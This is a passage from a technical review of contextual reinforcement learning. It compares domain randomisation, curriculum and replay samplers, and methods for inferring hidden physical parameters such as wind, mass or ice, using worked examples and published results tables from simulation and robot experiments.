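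On the Rubik's Cube, policies trained for two weeks averaged 3.8 successful moves with automatically set ranges and 1.8 with hand-set ones. The best policy, trained for months with far more computing power, averaged 26.8. In two of ten trials, it completed a full scramble of 43 moves, which is as hard as solving the cube. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the system had to estimate the angles from cameras, the average fell to 12.8 and no trial reached 43.

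Another experiment, run only in simulation, separated the effect of widening the ranges gradually from the effect of their width. OpenAI froze the ranges at four widths that the automatic method had reached and trained new policies on them from scratch. The policy trained on growing ranges learned much faster than all of these, and the new policies learned more slowly when their ranges were wider. This is good evidence that starting with narrow ranges speeds up training, but it does not show whether a policy trained for long enough on wide, fixed ranges would do equally well on the robot.

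The hand's policy used its recurrent memory. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at roughly four seconds. Erasing the memory partway through a trial made the next flips slower again. Redrawing the physics partway through also slowed the next flips and caused more failures, presumably because the policy kept acting on what it had inferred about the old physics. This is the behaviour expected of a history-dependent policy that infers the hidden context.

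*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) turns the idea of widening the range into an explicit optimisation problem. Its method, DORAEMON, looks for the most spread-out training distribution on which the policy still succeeds often enough:

```
maximise     entropy of p
subject to   success rate of the policy under p  ≥  α
             distance between p and the previous p  ≤  ε
```

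DORAEMON estimates the success rate under a new distribution by reweighting episodes it has already collected. If the rate falls below α, DORAEMON shifts the distribution until the policy succeeds more often. In simulation, the resulting policies solved their tasks over a wider range of dynamics than those from standard randomisation methods, and one transferred to a real manipulation task without further training. But neither DORAEMON nor OpenAI's method uses information about which contexts are likely in the real world, so both widen the range wherever the policy succeeds often enough, even in directions that do not matter for the robot.

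### Moving from easy contexts to the intended ones

*Self-paced learning*, which Klink and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning around 2020, trains a policy on easier contexts first and shifts towards a target distribution, chosen by the designer, as the policy improves. *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Sahraei Ardakani and Song, 2026) describes the rule for normally distributed contexts. If the policy's average return is below a threshold, the algorithm moves the distribution towards contexts with higher returns. Otherwise, it moves the distribution as close to the target as it can while keeping the predicted return above the threshold. A limit ε on the change per update prevents sudden jumps.

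Earlier versions searched numerically for each new distribution. Sahraei Ardakani and Song replace the search with a formula, which for one parameter with mean μ and standard deviation σ gives the following step towards easier contexts:

```
u      =  average of V(c) · (c − μ) over the sampled contexts c

new μ  =  μ + σ · √(2ε) · (sign of u)
```

V(c) is the return that the value estimator predicts in context c. Suppose the payload has a mean of 2 kilograms and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the predicted return is 80 at 1.5 kilograms and 40 at 2.5. Then u is −10, and an ε of 0.02 moves the mean down to 1.9 kilograms. Sahraei Ardakani and Song report that their method matches or beats earlier curriculum methods on three simulated tasks, especially when the context is hidden. They also prove that the training distribution eventually reaches the target, as long as the policy keeps meeting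 the threshold.

*Self-Paced Context Evaluation for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Eimer, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2021) presents SPaCE, a method that works with a finite set of contexts and needs no target or measure of difficulty. After each update, SPaCE calculates how much the predicted return rose in each context and trains next on those with the largest rises. When the average prediction stops changing much, it adds more contexts to the set it trains on. If the predictions converge, the set eventually includes every context.

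Eimer and colleagues compared SPaCE with *round robin*, which takes the contexts in turn. With three pole lengths on CartPole, a small DQN agent reached an average of about 150 with SPaCE and 25 with round robin. Across all the experiments, SPaCE learned up to ten times faster than round robin or self-paced learning. The CartPole result may be largely due to the weak learner. Mráz and Biedenkapp used PPO with seven pole lengths, and plain static training scored above 400 out of 500. The agents that Eimer and colleagues trained also received the context, so their results do not show that SPaCE helps when the context is hidden.

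### Replaying the conditions with the most regret

*Prioritised level replay* stores training environments, called levels, and replays those where the policy seems to have the most left to learn. It ranks levels by an estimate of regret based on the value estimator's errors, because calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return, which is seldom known.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with a theoretical guarantee. Before each episode, the algorithm randomly chooses whether to replay a stored level or try a new one. It trains the policy only on replayed levels and uses new ones just to measure regret. If this process reaches an equilibrium, the policy achieves minimax regret.

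Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, compares replay with uniform sampling on the 16 Procgen video games. Replay alone significantly reduced the generalisation gap on seven games, another method alone on five, and the two combined on ten. In the benchmark's hard mode, methods using replay also had higher returns on both training and test levels. However, Procgen mostly varies layouts and graphics that the agent can see, and does not test generalisation to hidden winds or masses.

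A related method, PAIRED, trains a generator to build levels where one student does much better than another, and uses the difference in their performance as its estimate of regret. On a car-racing task, the generator often produced simple tracks that happened to suit one of the students. Replay avoided this problem by choosing the most challenging tracks from randomly generated ones.

Rutherford and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether the usual estimates track regret at all. They found that the estimates correlated with the policy's success rate instead, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Their alternative runs the policy several times on each of many random levels and calculates

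```
learnability  =  p · (1 − p)
```

where p is the share of successful runs. The score is zero for levels where the policy always succeeds or always fails, and highest where it succeeds half the time. Training on the highest-scoring levels beat existing regret-based methods in several tasks with a clear success or failure.

One answer is that the criticism applies to the estimates, not to minimax regret as an aim. Learnability also has a weakness with hidden variables. If success depends on a coin toss that the agent cannot predict, the success rate p stays at one half and the level keeps the highest possible score, although there is nothing left to learn. Another problem is that earlier guarantees applied only if training converged. A 2025 follow-up by Monette, Rutherford and colleagues addresses this with an algorithm that is proven to converge.

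### Selecting a few contexts or asking a language model

*Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Cho et al., 2024) trains separate policies on a few selected contexts, because training on many takes a lot of computation. The algorithm predicts a policy's return in a new context by taking its return in the training context and subtracting a loss proportional to the distance between the two contexts. After each round of training, it updates its predictions and selects the context with the greatest predicted overall improvement.

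For example, suppose payloads range from 0 to 1 kilogram, all specialists do equally well at their own payload, and each loses 40 points per kilogram of difference from that payload. The best first choice is 0.5 kilograms, with an average loss of 10 points if all payloads are equally likely. Adding a policy trained at one sixth of a kilogram reduces the average loss to 6.7 points, and adding another at five sixths reduces it to 3.3, the lowest possible with three policies.

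Cho and colleagues report up to 43 times better sample efficiency than standard baselines on traffic and control tasks. But their approach assigns each test context the policy that does best there, so if the context is hidden, someone has to identify it first or try out the policies, as Koppejan and Whiteson did with their ten helicopter networks.

DrEureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to propose the ranges over which physical parameters are randomised in training. The language model first writes a reward function, and a policy trains on it. The system then varies each parameter on its own to find the values at which this policy still works. From these limits, the language model proposes several sets of ranges, which the researchers use to train the final policies. On a real four-legged robot, these policies walked 34 per cent faster and 20 per cent further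 than one trained with a reward and ranges designed by people. Both the reward and the ranges differed, so this result does not show how much the ranges contributed.

### When a curriculum teaches wrong beliefs

Most of these methods train on some contexts more often than those contexts will occur in use. This can be harmful when a variable is hidden, because the training distribution acts as the policy's prior over that variable, as in the wind example. A driving policy trained mainly on icy roads will act as if ice is likely and drive too slowly in good weather. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues call the problem *curriculum-induced covariate shift*.

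They demonstrate it with a game in which an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the agent cannot tell which. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. If the apple is correct 70 per cent of the time in use, always choosing it earns 2.1 on average, while always choosing the banana earns 3.0. But if a curriculum makes the apple correct in 90 per cent of training episodes, choosing the apple earns 2.7 in training and choosing the banana earns 1.0. The policy therefore learns to choose the apple, and earns 2.1 in use instead of 3.0.

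The distortion does no harm if the agent's observations fully reveal the context before it has to act, as long as training includes every context that occurs in use. Whether it does harm also depends on the method. Self-paced learning ends at the target distribution, so further training can correct early distortions if the target matches real conditions. Regret-based replay has no such endpoint. In the fruit game, an agent that prefers bananas has high regret on apple levels, so replay selects more apple levels until the agent switches to preferring apples, and then it selects more banana levels.

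The simplest remedy is to draw the hidden variable from its true distribution and let the curriculum control everything else. In the fruit game, the curriculum chooses the number of rooms but not the correct fruit. This approach did best over 200 million training steps and ten runs. Ordinary replay did worst. Uniform sampling levelled off at a return of around 1.0 because the agent had difficulty learning to cross the rooms.

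This remedy has a cost when the rare values require practice. A car that meets ice only as often as it occurs in reality may never learn to handle it. SAMPLR, the method that Jiang, Dennis and colleagues propose, lets the curriculum oversample ice but corrects what the policy learns from it. At each step, it does the following:

1. Take the history of the current episode, which may be on an unusually icy track.
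2. Calculate how likely each amount of ice is given that history, using the true distribution as the prior.
3. Draw an amount of ice from this belief. In a second simulator, put the car in the same physical state and redraw the ice accordingly.
4. Apply the policy's action there, and train on the resulting reward and next state.

The actual episode continues on the icy track, so the policy still gets into difficult situations. But it learns from consequences that are as likely as they would be in reality after the same history.

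In the experiment, each tile of a racing track has ice with probability q, which is drawn for each track from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of about 6 per cent. Suppose the curriculum picks a track with 40 per cent ice, and 4 of the first 10 tiles are icy. If the history reveals which tiles had ice, the corrected probability of ice on the next tile is (1 + 4)/(16 + 10), or 19 per cent. After 40 icy tiles out of 100, it rises to 35 per cent. The correction therefore has less effect as evidence for an icy track accumulates.

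The policies trained for 5 million steps on generated tracks, then drove longer and more complex Formula 1 tracks without further training. Ice has no friction and is invisible in the images the policies receive. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

| Ice in the test | Uniform sampling | Ordinary replay | Replay with true ice distribution | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
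| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR clearly improves performance at 40 and 60 per cent ice and does not measurably reduce it under the true distribution. Under that distribution, however, it performs only as well as the simpler remedy, and fewer than one track in 2,000 has more than 40 per cent ice. Its value therefore depends on how much failures in very rare conditions matter.

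Ordinary replay chose tracks with too little ice, which is the opposite of the failure in the icy-road example. The probable cause is that returns are higher on dry tracks and regret grows with returns. An adaptive sampler can therefore distort beliefs in a direction its designer does not expect.

SAMPLR can be used only if the designer knows or can estimate the true distribution and can reset the simulator to an exact physical state. The experiment used the exact probabilities for the ice, whereas a complicated robot would need an approximation.

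### Changing the context within an episode

Mráz and Biedenkapp (August 2026) varied the context within episodes, using schedules that included smooth waves, random drift and sudden jumps. For policies without access to the context, the best schedule raised the score from 410 to 463 on CartPole, from 92 to 131 on BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot carrying an off-centre payload) and from 104 to 592 on CarRacing with a payload shifted sideways. The scores combine contexts inside and outside the training range.

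These gains are probably overstated, because Mráz and Biedenkapp chose the best schedules using the same test scores that they report. For each family of schedules, they kept the configuration with the highest final test score, then highlighted the best family. The median family gives a more cautious estimate, but its configuration was still chosen by test score.

| Task, context hidden | Fixed within episodes | Median family | Best family | Families that beat fixed |
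|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 410 | 415 | 463 | 7 of 10 |
| BipedalWalker | 92 | 104 | 131 | 7 of 9 |
| CarRacing, payload shifted sideways | 104 | 361 | 592 | 9 of 9 |
| CarRacing, payload shifted lengthways | 522 | 308 | 603 | 3 of 9 |

On CartPole, nearly all of the main reported gain depends on choosing the right family. The two CarRacing rows differ mainly in their baselines. With the sideways payload, fixed-context training peaked at 618 and then declined, so much of the improvement came from avoiding a late collapse. With the lengthways payload, the baseline declined less, and most schedules made the policy worse.

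A separate search by Mráz and Biedenkapp shows how unreliable such selection can be. They used an automated tool to find schedules with several stages, ranking each schedule on three or four training runs. When they retrained the top schedules with eight or ten runs, the rankings changed substantially and some schedules performed worse than the fixed-context baseline.

It is also unclear whether the schedules stayed within the fixed-context training range. Several turn back or stop at "bounds", but the paper does not state that these are the ends of that range. On CartPole, fixed-context training used poles of 0.35 to 0.75 metres, and the out-of-range tests used lengths from 0.06 to 0.12 and from 0.92 to 1.32 metres. If a schedule reached the out-of-range lengths, its policy had already trained on some of the test conditions, and part of its gain would come from the wider range, not from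 changing the context within an episode.

The gains may arise because a changing context takes the agent to more states. To test this on CartPole, Mráz and Biedenkapp divided the possible combinations of position, speed, angle and angular speed into 20,736 cells and counted how many each agent visited. All the training methods covered between 6.5 and 6.8 per cent of the cells, with no significant difference between them. Results on BipedalWalker were similar.

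They conclude that the benefit comes from the order of experiences within an episode. Running eight environments in parallel brought no reliable gain, which is consistent with this conclusion because it mixes contexts in each update without changing them during an episode. But the count covered only states, not pole lengths. An agent can visit the same states with many more pole lengths, and that could help even if the order does not matter.

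### The same samplers side by side

In *Observations Meet Actions*, Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared four samplers using the same learning algorithm, SAC, without giving the policy the context. They scaled the cart's mass, the pole's mass and the pole's length together on CartPole, and body mass on the other tasks. The scale ranged from 0.75 to 2 in training and from 0.5 to 2.5 in testing, so about three-eighths of the tests were outside the training range. The test returns below are averages over five training runs.

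| Sampler | CartPole | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | **384** | **1,266** | 1,716 | 2,450 | 1,685 | 2,018 |
| Round robin | 337 | 1,154 | 1,545 | **2,832** | **1,716** | **2,080** |
| SPaCE | 243 | 1,170 | **1,763** | 2,599 | 1,531 | 1,998 |
| Self-paced | 294 | 1,153 | 1,390 | 2,615 | 1,540 | 1,387 |

No sampler led on every task, and the two that do not adapt to the policy led on five of the six between them. Most of the leads were small, and only the one on CartPole exceeded the typical variation between training runs. SPaCE beat round robin on only two tasks, whereas Eimer and colleagues found that it had a large advantage when the policy received the context. Round robin did well even though it trained on only four values, the highest 1.75, on every task except CartPole.

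Gu and colleagues tested these samplers as baselines for their own method, BCPO, which infers a summary of the context from the last ten steps. They describe BCPO as dominant on five of the six tasks, but in their table of final test returns it leads on three: HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. On Humanoid it beats round robin by only 25 points.

The samplers rank very differently on training scores than on test scores. On the training contexts, self-paced learning scored higher than the other three samplers on four of the six tasks, including Humanoid, where it scored 2,201. On the wider test range, its Humanoid score fell to 1,387, more than 600 points below any of the others. Gu and colleagues attribute such losses to forgetting, in which the policy can lose skills it learned earlier when the training distribution shifts.

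## Experiments that hide, reveal or infer the context

The comparison of samplers changed which contexts a policy trained on and left its inputs alone. Other experiments do the reverse.

An experimenter can withhold the *label*, which is the true value of a hidden variable such as wind or payload, and can separately withhold the history of observations and actions from which a policy might infer that value. For example, a drone's policy might receive the last second of flight data without a wind reading, or the reverse. Experiments on "hiding the context" often withhold both, which can reduce performance far more than withholding the label alone.

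### Adding the label to the inputs

Benjamins and colleagues built CARL, a benchmark that adds variable contexts to familiar simulated tasks. In their first experiment, they trained a policy to swing up a pendulum at the default settings, then multiplied one parameter at a time by factors from 0.1 to 2.2 and ran ten test episodes at each value. Changing gravity, the pendulum's length, the maximum speed or the simulator's time step often ruined the policy's performance, while changing the range of starting angles or speeds made little difference. The policy did poorly with very short and very long pendulums, and its performance changed gradually between them. It also did poorly when the maximum speed was below 0.7 times its default, but above that threshold the effect abruptly disappeared. Some of these settings may be impossible for any policy, but it is unclear which, because the experiment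 included no specialist policies trained on them for comparison.

Benjamins and colleagues drew 64 CartPole pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75 and trained one policy on all of them in turn, without giving it the length. They also trained a separate specialist policy for each length. On the same 64 lengths, the shared policy's mean and median scores were at least 30 points lower than the specialists', and it completed about 40 per cent fewer episodes. The gap was smaller in a similar test on Pendulum.

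Every test length had occurred in training, so the loss of performance was not a failure to generalise to new lengths. Hiding the length might have caused it, as the theory of conflict states predicts, but so might learning 64 tasks with one network. Testing which explanation is right would require another policy that trains on all 64 lengths and receives the length.

Benjamins and colleagues also compared policies with and without the label on other tasks, appending it to the observation. On Walker, a two-legged robot in a medium of varying viscosity, policies with the label learned faster and more steadily and reached higher returns. The best version received only the viscosity, and policies that also received the parameters that never changed did worse in testing. On Pendulum with a varying length, 20 training runs per version showed no meaningful difference in the mean. Policies with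 the label did better at some unseen lengths, while those without it did far better in one part of the range.

The last tests on CartPole varied two parameters at once. When pole length and the time between decisions varied, both versions did fairly well inside the training range and over sizeable areas outside it, and the version with the label handled more of the long intervals. When pole length and gravity varied, the version without the label did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of length and gravity cancel out. This is plausible, because how fast a pole topples depends largely on gravity divided by length, so a long pole in strong gravity can behave much like the default one. Neither version worked reliably on new combinations of values seen in training.

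### Giving the label only to the value estimator

In the method of Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *AACC*, the value estimator receives an encoded version of the context and the policy receives only the current observation. Training changes the policy in the direction

```
average over contexts, observations and actions of   Q(c, o, a) · ∇ log π(a | o)
```

where Q is the return to expect after action a, given observation o and context c.

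Suppose a drone's return is usually 90 in calm air and 50 in a gale, and half its flights are in each. It then tries a new action in a gale and gets a return of 55. An estimator that isn't given the wind conditions predicts about 70, so training discourages the action. If the estimator is given the wind conditions, it predicts 50, and training encourages the action.

Yue and colleagues also state that averaging the context-aware estimates over the training distribution gives the ordinary estimate for each observation. This holds only if observations carry no information about the context, but a drone's tilt carries a lot. This objection doesn't affect the formula above, because the context and observation together make up a complete state.

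Their experiments include a fixed-wing aircraft that must hold its course and altitude in varying wind, and a four-legged robot with 17 varying parameters. The table compares four arrangements. "Reshaped" tests draw contexts from a new distribution within the training bounds, and "shifted" tests move the range slightly. Scores are average returns over five training runs.

| What receives the label | Aircraft, reshaped | Aircraft, shifted | Robot, reshaped | Robot, shifted |
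|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither network | 7,688 | 8,017 | 2,380 | 1,492 |
| Value estimator | 8,485 | 8,353 | 3,271 | 1,789 |
| Policy | 6,996 | 4,139 | 956 | −613 |
| Both networks | 7,879 | 7,355 | 2,065 | −319 |

Giving the label only to the value estimator produced the best score in every column, but in the shifted tests its lead over giving neither network the label was smaller than the variation between runs. On CartPole, the easiest task, the policy did best when neither network received the label.

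Giving the policy the label lowered returns more than giving it to the value estimator raised them. When Yue and colleagues varied how many numbers describing the context the robot's policy received, the average return was 3,530 with none, 2,607 with one and 1,353 with the most. A policy that receives the label could learn to ignore it and do as well as a policy without it, so a deficit within the training range is a failure of training. Yue and colleagues suggest that the value estimator makes better use of the label because it learns by supervised regression, while the policy learns from a less direct signal.

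They also varied the training winds while keeping the inputs the same. In the tests, one component of the wind was drawn uniformly between −30 and 30. Aircraft policies trained at a single wind value did not generalise across this range. Training on the whole continuous range worked better than training on two, three or five fixed values.

### Estimating the context from recent history

AACC's policy has no memory, so it cannot adjust to the context it happens to be in. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, add that ability with a method called Rapid Motor Adaptation, which they developed for a four-legged robot. It trains in two phases:

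1. An encoder compresses 17 context values into eight numbers, z. The values cover the payload's mass and position, the strength of each motor, friction and the height of the ground. The policy receives z along with the robot's state and its previous action, and reinforcement learning trains the encoder and policy together.
2. Another network, the adapter, learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. This is supervised learning, because the simulator can supply the right answer.

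```
z = encoder(c)        ẑ = adapter(last 50 states and actions)

loss = ‖ ẑ − z ‖²
```

When deployed, the policy receives the estimate ẑ in place of z. It also receives ẑ during the second phase, even though the estimates are poor at first. If it received the true z, the data would contain only good walking, and the adapter would not be trained on the awkward situations that its errors cause.

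Kumar and colleagues tested the method in simulation with three trained policies and 1,000 episodes for each.

| Policy | Successful episodes | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, no context | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Estimate of the 17 raw values | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Same policy without its adapter | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| Oracle, true z | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

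The adapter recovered about four-fifths of the difference in success rate between the randomised policy and the oracle. The test ranges were slightly wider than the training ranges, with payloads of up to 7 kilograms instead of 6, for example. If the six listed parameters were independent and uniform, about nine test contexts in ten had at least one parameter outside its training range. The context also changed about once a second during testing, compared with once every 2.5 seconds in training.

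The randomised policy was trained without the label and had almost no history when tested, so we can't tell which of these lowered its score. Kumar and colleagues tried giving a policy the history directly, without a separate adapter. They report that it walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation, but they give no figures.

An encoder can also learn without any target for z. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024), an encoder turns 20 recent transitions into two numbers and learns directly from the training losses of the policy and value estimator. The method never uses the value of the context, but training requires knowing which stored transitions came from the same context. Ndir and colleagues compared this encoder with one that first learns to predict the next state and then stays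 fixed. On their scale, 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 the score of a policy trained only at the default setting.

| Task | In range, policy's objective | In range, prediction | Out of range, policy's objective | Out of range, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Pendulum | 1.01 | 0.47 | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| MountainCar | 0.32 | 0.58 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
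| Ant | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

Training the encoder on the policy's own objective produced the better encoder on three tasks but clearly the worse one on MountainCar. On Ant, a four-legged robot with a varying torso mass, the policy that received the true mass did worse than every other policy, including the one with no context. The scale of the mass input may be part of the reason. The training masses ranged from 25 to 75 and could outweigh joint angles of a radian or two if the masses were not rescaled.

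A more accurate estimate of the context did not guarantee a better policy. On Pendulum, the true length could be reconstructed slightly more accurately from the predictive encoder's output, yet the policy using that encoder scored far lower. Kumar and colleagues found something similar when a network estimated the 17 raw values instead of z. Different parameters can have identical effects on the robot's movement. The network then cannot use the history to tell them apart, and the policy does not need it to.

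### Familiar and unfamiliar cars

Rapid Motor Adaptation requires the designer to end the first phase and choose which version of the policy the adapter will learn to match. SPARC, introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026), removes this step by training everything at once. An expert policy receives the encoded context and learns by reinforcement, with value estimators that also receive the context. An adapter policy regularly copies the expert's weights outside the context encoder, but replaces the encoded context with an estimate from history, which is trained with the same squared-error loss. The target keeps changing because the encoder is still learning. The adapter policy, rather than the expert, collects the experience, so training can correct the errors it would make in use.

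Grooten and colleagues tested SPARC in Gran Turismo 7, a detailed racing simulator with about 500 cars. An algorithm ranked the cars by how unusual they were in mass, dimensions, weight distribution, drive train and other features. The policies trained on the 400 or so most typical cars and were tested on the 100 or so most unusual ones. The table shows the percentage of unseen cars that completed a lap, averaged over three training runs.

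| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100.0 |
| Observation and history, no label in training | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100.0 |
| SPARC | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100.0 |
| Oracle | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 |

On the training cars, the oracle had the fastest average lap times on all three tracks and completed at least 99 per cent of its laps. With unfamiliar cars, it ranked last on two tracks but still led narrowly on the Nürburgring, a 25-kilometre circuit where the observation-only policy failed even with some training cars. Detailed knowledge of the car evidently helped with the training cars, but with unfamiliar ones it helped only on the Nürburgring, the hardest track.

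On Grand Valley, SPARC finished laps with about three more cars in every hundred than the observation-only policy. Grooten and colleagues divide each lap time by that of the game's built-in driver and count an unfinished lap as 2.0. On this measure, SPARC averages 1.049 and the observation-only policy 1.064. Without the unfinished laps, the averages are about 1.03 and 1.02. SPARC's completed laps were therefore not faster on average, though it completed them with more cars, some of them presumably hard to drive.

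A more controlled experiment used one car and varied its engine power and mass, from 75 to 125 per cent of the default in training and from 50 to 150 per cent in testing. Of the 441 combinations tested, 320 lay outside the training range, giving 960 out-of-range tests across three training runs. SPARC failed to complete a lap in one of these tests, the oracle in seven and the observation-only policy in twelve.

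In three robot simulations, the hidden variable was the wind. The test winds covered an interval twice as large as the training winds, for instance from −10 to 10 along one axis for HalfCheetah. These are average returns in the out-of-range winds only, over five training runs:

| Policy | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 5,725 | 1,274 | 2,496 |
| Observation and history, no label in training | 8,760 | 1,367 | 1,535 |
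| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 9,034 | 1,308 | 2,306 |
| SPARC | 10,018 | 1,348 | 2,528 |
| Oracle | 7,821 | 1,710 | 2,325 |

On HalfCheetah, adding the history raised the return by about 3,000 points without the label, and SPARC's use of the label in training added another 1,250. On Hopper, knowing the wind helped most. On Walker2d, SPARC scored 32 points higher than the observation-only policy, which means little when the standard errors exceed 200, and the policy trained with the history but without the label did worst by a wide margin. A policy with memory could infer the wind, but it may not learn to do so in training.

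### Why the true value can mislead

When tested outside the training range, a policy that relies on the context label receives a value it never trained on. Unfamiliar label values may also have disturbed the policies that Chapman and colleagues trained in a single context. An observation-only policy avoids this problem, because a car with an unusual mass often still has speeds and positions similar to those of ordinary cars.

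When a label has several components that vary together in training, their effects are hard to separate. Suppose mass and width rise together in all the training cars, and each step up in both requires braking one metre earlier. The training data then cannot show which of the two matters. The network might learn to brake half a metre earlier for each step in mass and half a metre earlier for each step in width. If only mass matters, it will brake half a metre too late in a car that is one step heavier but no wider. Grooten and colleagues chose unusual cars for testing, so their test set probably included many such combinations.

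The label can also be incomplete. After a game update changed Gran Turismo's physics, Grooten and colleagues retested the old policies on the unusual cars at Grand Valley. The oracle failed with around 10 per cent of the cars and SPARC with fewer than 5 per cent. The oracle's label accurately described the car but not the new physics, whereas SPARC's history reflected both.

### Contexts in learned world models

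Some agents learn their own simulator, called a *world model*, and train their policy on episodes that the model generates. A well-known example is Dreamer, whose world model has a recurrent memory. Dreamer can therefore still use the history of observations when the context label is hidden.

*Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) compared appending the label to Dreamer's observations with building it into the world model, so that it directly shaped the model's predictions and was an input to the policy. CartPole varied gravity and pole length, and Walker varied gravity and motor strength. Varied training used 100 contexts per agent. The scores below come from tests with both parameters outside the training range, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert trained at or near the test context.

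| Agent | CartPole, images | Walker, images | Walker, sensor values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at default, no label | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Varied training, no label | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Varied training, label appended | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Varied training, label built in | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Inside the training range, every agent trained on varied contexts scored at least 0.95. Outside it, varying the contexts improved scores in every column. Revealing the contexts improved scores with images, more on CartPole than on Walker, but slightly lowered them on Walker with sensor values. Across all their tasks, Prasanna and colleagues found that building the label in was better on average than appending it.

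They then had the world models reconstruct images of poles longer or shorter than any in training. With the label appended, the model drew the longest or shortest pole from the training range. With the label built in, it drew a blurred pole somewhat shorter than the shortest familiar one when the pole was short, and added pixels to the end of the longest familiar one when the pole was long. Appending the label effectively clipped unfamiliar lengths to the nearest familiar length, which may explain part of the difference on CartPole.

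An agent can also infer a context for its world model. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* adds an encoder to Dreamer that learns from a short window of history by predicting the next observation. On the ball-in-cup task, agents trained with gravity between 4.9 and 14.7 were tested far outside that range, at values as low as 0.98. With sensor values as input, the agent with the encoder scored 0.37, compared with about 0.20 for plain Dreamer with varied training and 0.23 and 0.28 for the two agents given the true context label. The order was the same with images. On Walker with images, however, an agent given the true label scored 0.78 and the agent with the encoder 0.76, so inferred context was not always better outside the training range.

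The encoder outputs eight numbers. Changing the most influential one made the predicted ball swing faster and on a shorter string. The encoder had combined gravity and string length, which makes sense because a ball's rate of swing depends on their ratio.

### When the right actions are opposites

In most of these tasks, a policy with no information about the context can choose a compromise. If a light object needs a push of 1 to reach its target and a heavier one needs 1.3, a push of 1.15 misses each target by about a tenth of the distance. No compromise works if an unseen switch may have reversed the motor, as in the linear control problem where b could be 1 or −1, because the two correct pushes are opposite and average to zero.

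*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* presents a benchmark built around such cases. Some tasks, which reverse the motors or swap two control channels, are termed *non-overlapping* because every memoryless policy without the context label must do badly in at least one context. The *overlapping* tasks vary only quantities such as friction, gravity or motor strength, so one policy can do well in every context.

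The benchmark's own method uses a *hypernetwork*, a network that generates weights for other networks. An encoder estimates the context from recent history, and the hypernetwork uses this estimate to set some of the policy's weights. This suits reversed motors. If m is 1 for a normal motor and −1 for a reversed one, the correct push from position x is −m · x, which multiplies the context by the observation. A hypernetwork can set the policy's weight to −m directly, whereas a policy with the context appended to its input has to approximate the product with sums and thresholds. The encoder and hypernetwork are trained only to predict how the state will change, so errors in those predictions can carry over to the policy.

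The comparison also includes Amago, an agent that has a recurrent memory and receives no context label, and the Decision Adapter, a hypernetwork method that receives the true context. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine results from training, in-range and out-of-range contexts.

| Policy | Label in use | History in use | Overlapping tasks | Non-overlapping tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | No | No | 0.71 | 0.41 |
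| Amago | No | Yes | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Shared hypernetwork | No | Yes | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Label appended | Yes | No | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | Yes | No | 0.75 | 0.77 |

On overlapping tasks, withholding both the label and the history reduced performance little or not at all, and on Walker, plain domain randomisation slightly beat both policies with the true label. On non-overlapping tasks, only the policy with neither the label nor the history did disastrously. Amago did almost as well as the policy with the label appended, because a single push and its result are enough to reveal a reversed motor. This is the clearest evidence that we can learn little about hidden context in general from results for memoryless policies.

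The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since Amago uses a different learning algorithm and many more parameters than the other policies. Its scores also varied by task. With reversed motors, it scored 853 on the harder of two arm-reaching tasks, against 266 for domain randomisation and 683 for the policy with the label appended. On CartPole with reversed motors, it scored 639, no better than domain randomisation's 644. The shared hypernetwork scored 967 on that task without the label, so the history contained enough information to do better, but Amago had not learned to use it.

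## Controlled tests on physical robots

In a simulator, the experimenter knows the true context and can run thousands of episodes, whereas on a real robot friction and delays are partly unknown, every trial takes time, and parts break. An experimenter can still take two policies that differ in one feature of their training, such as whether masses varied or whether the policy had memory, and run both on the same robot. This also exposes both policies to physical effects that the simulator leaves out.

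### Training with and without randomisation

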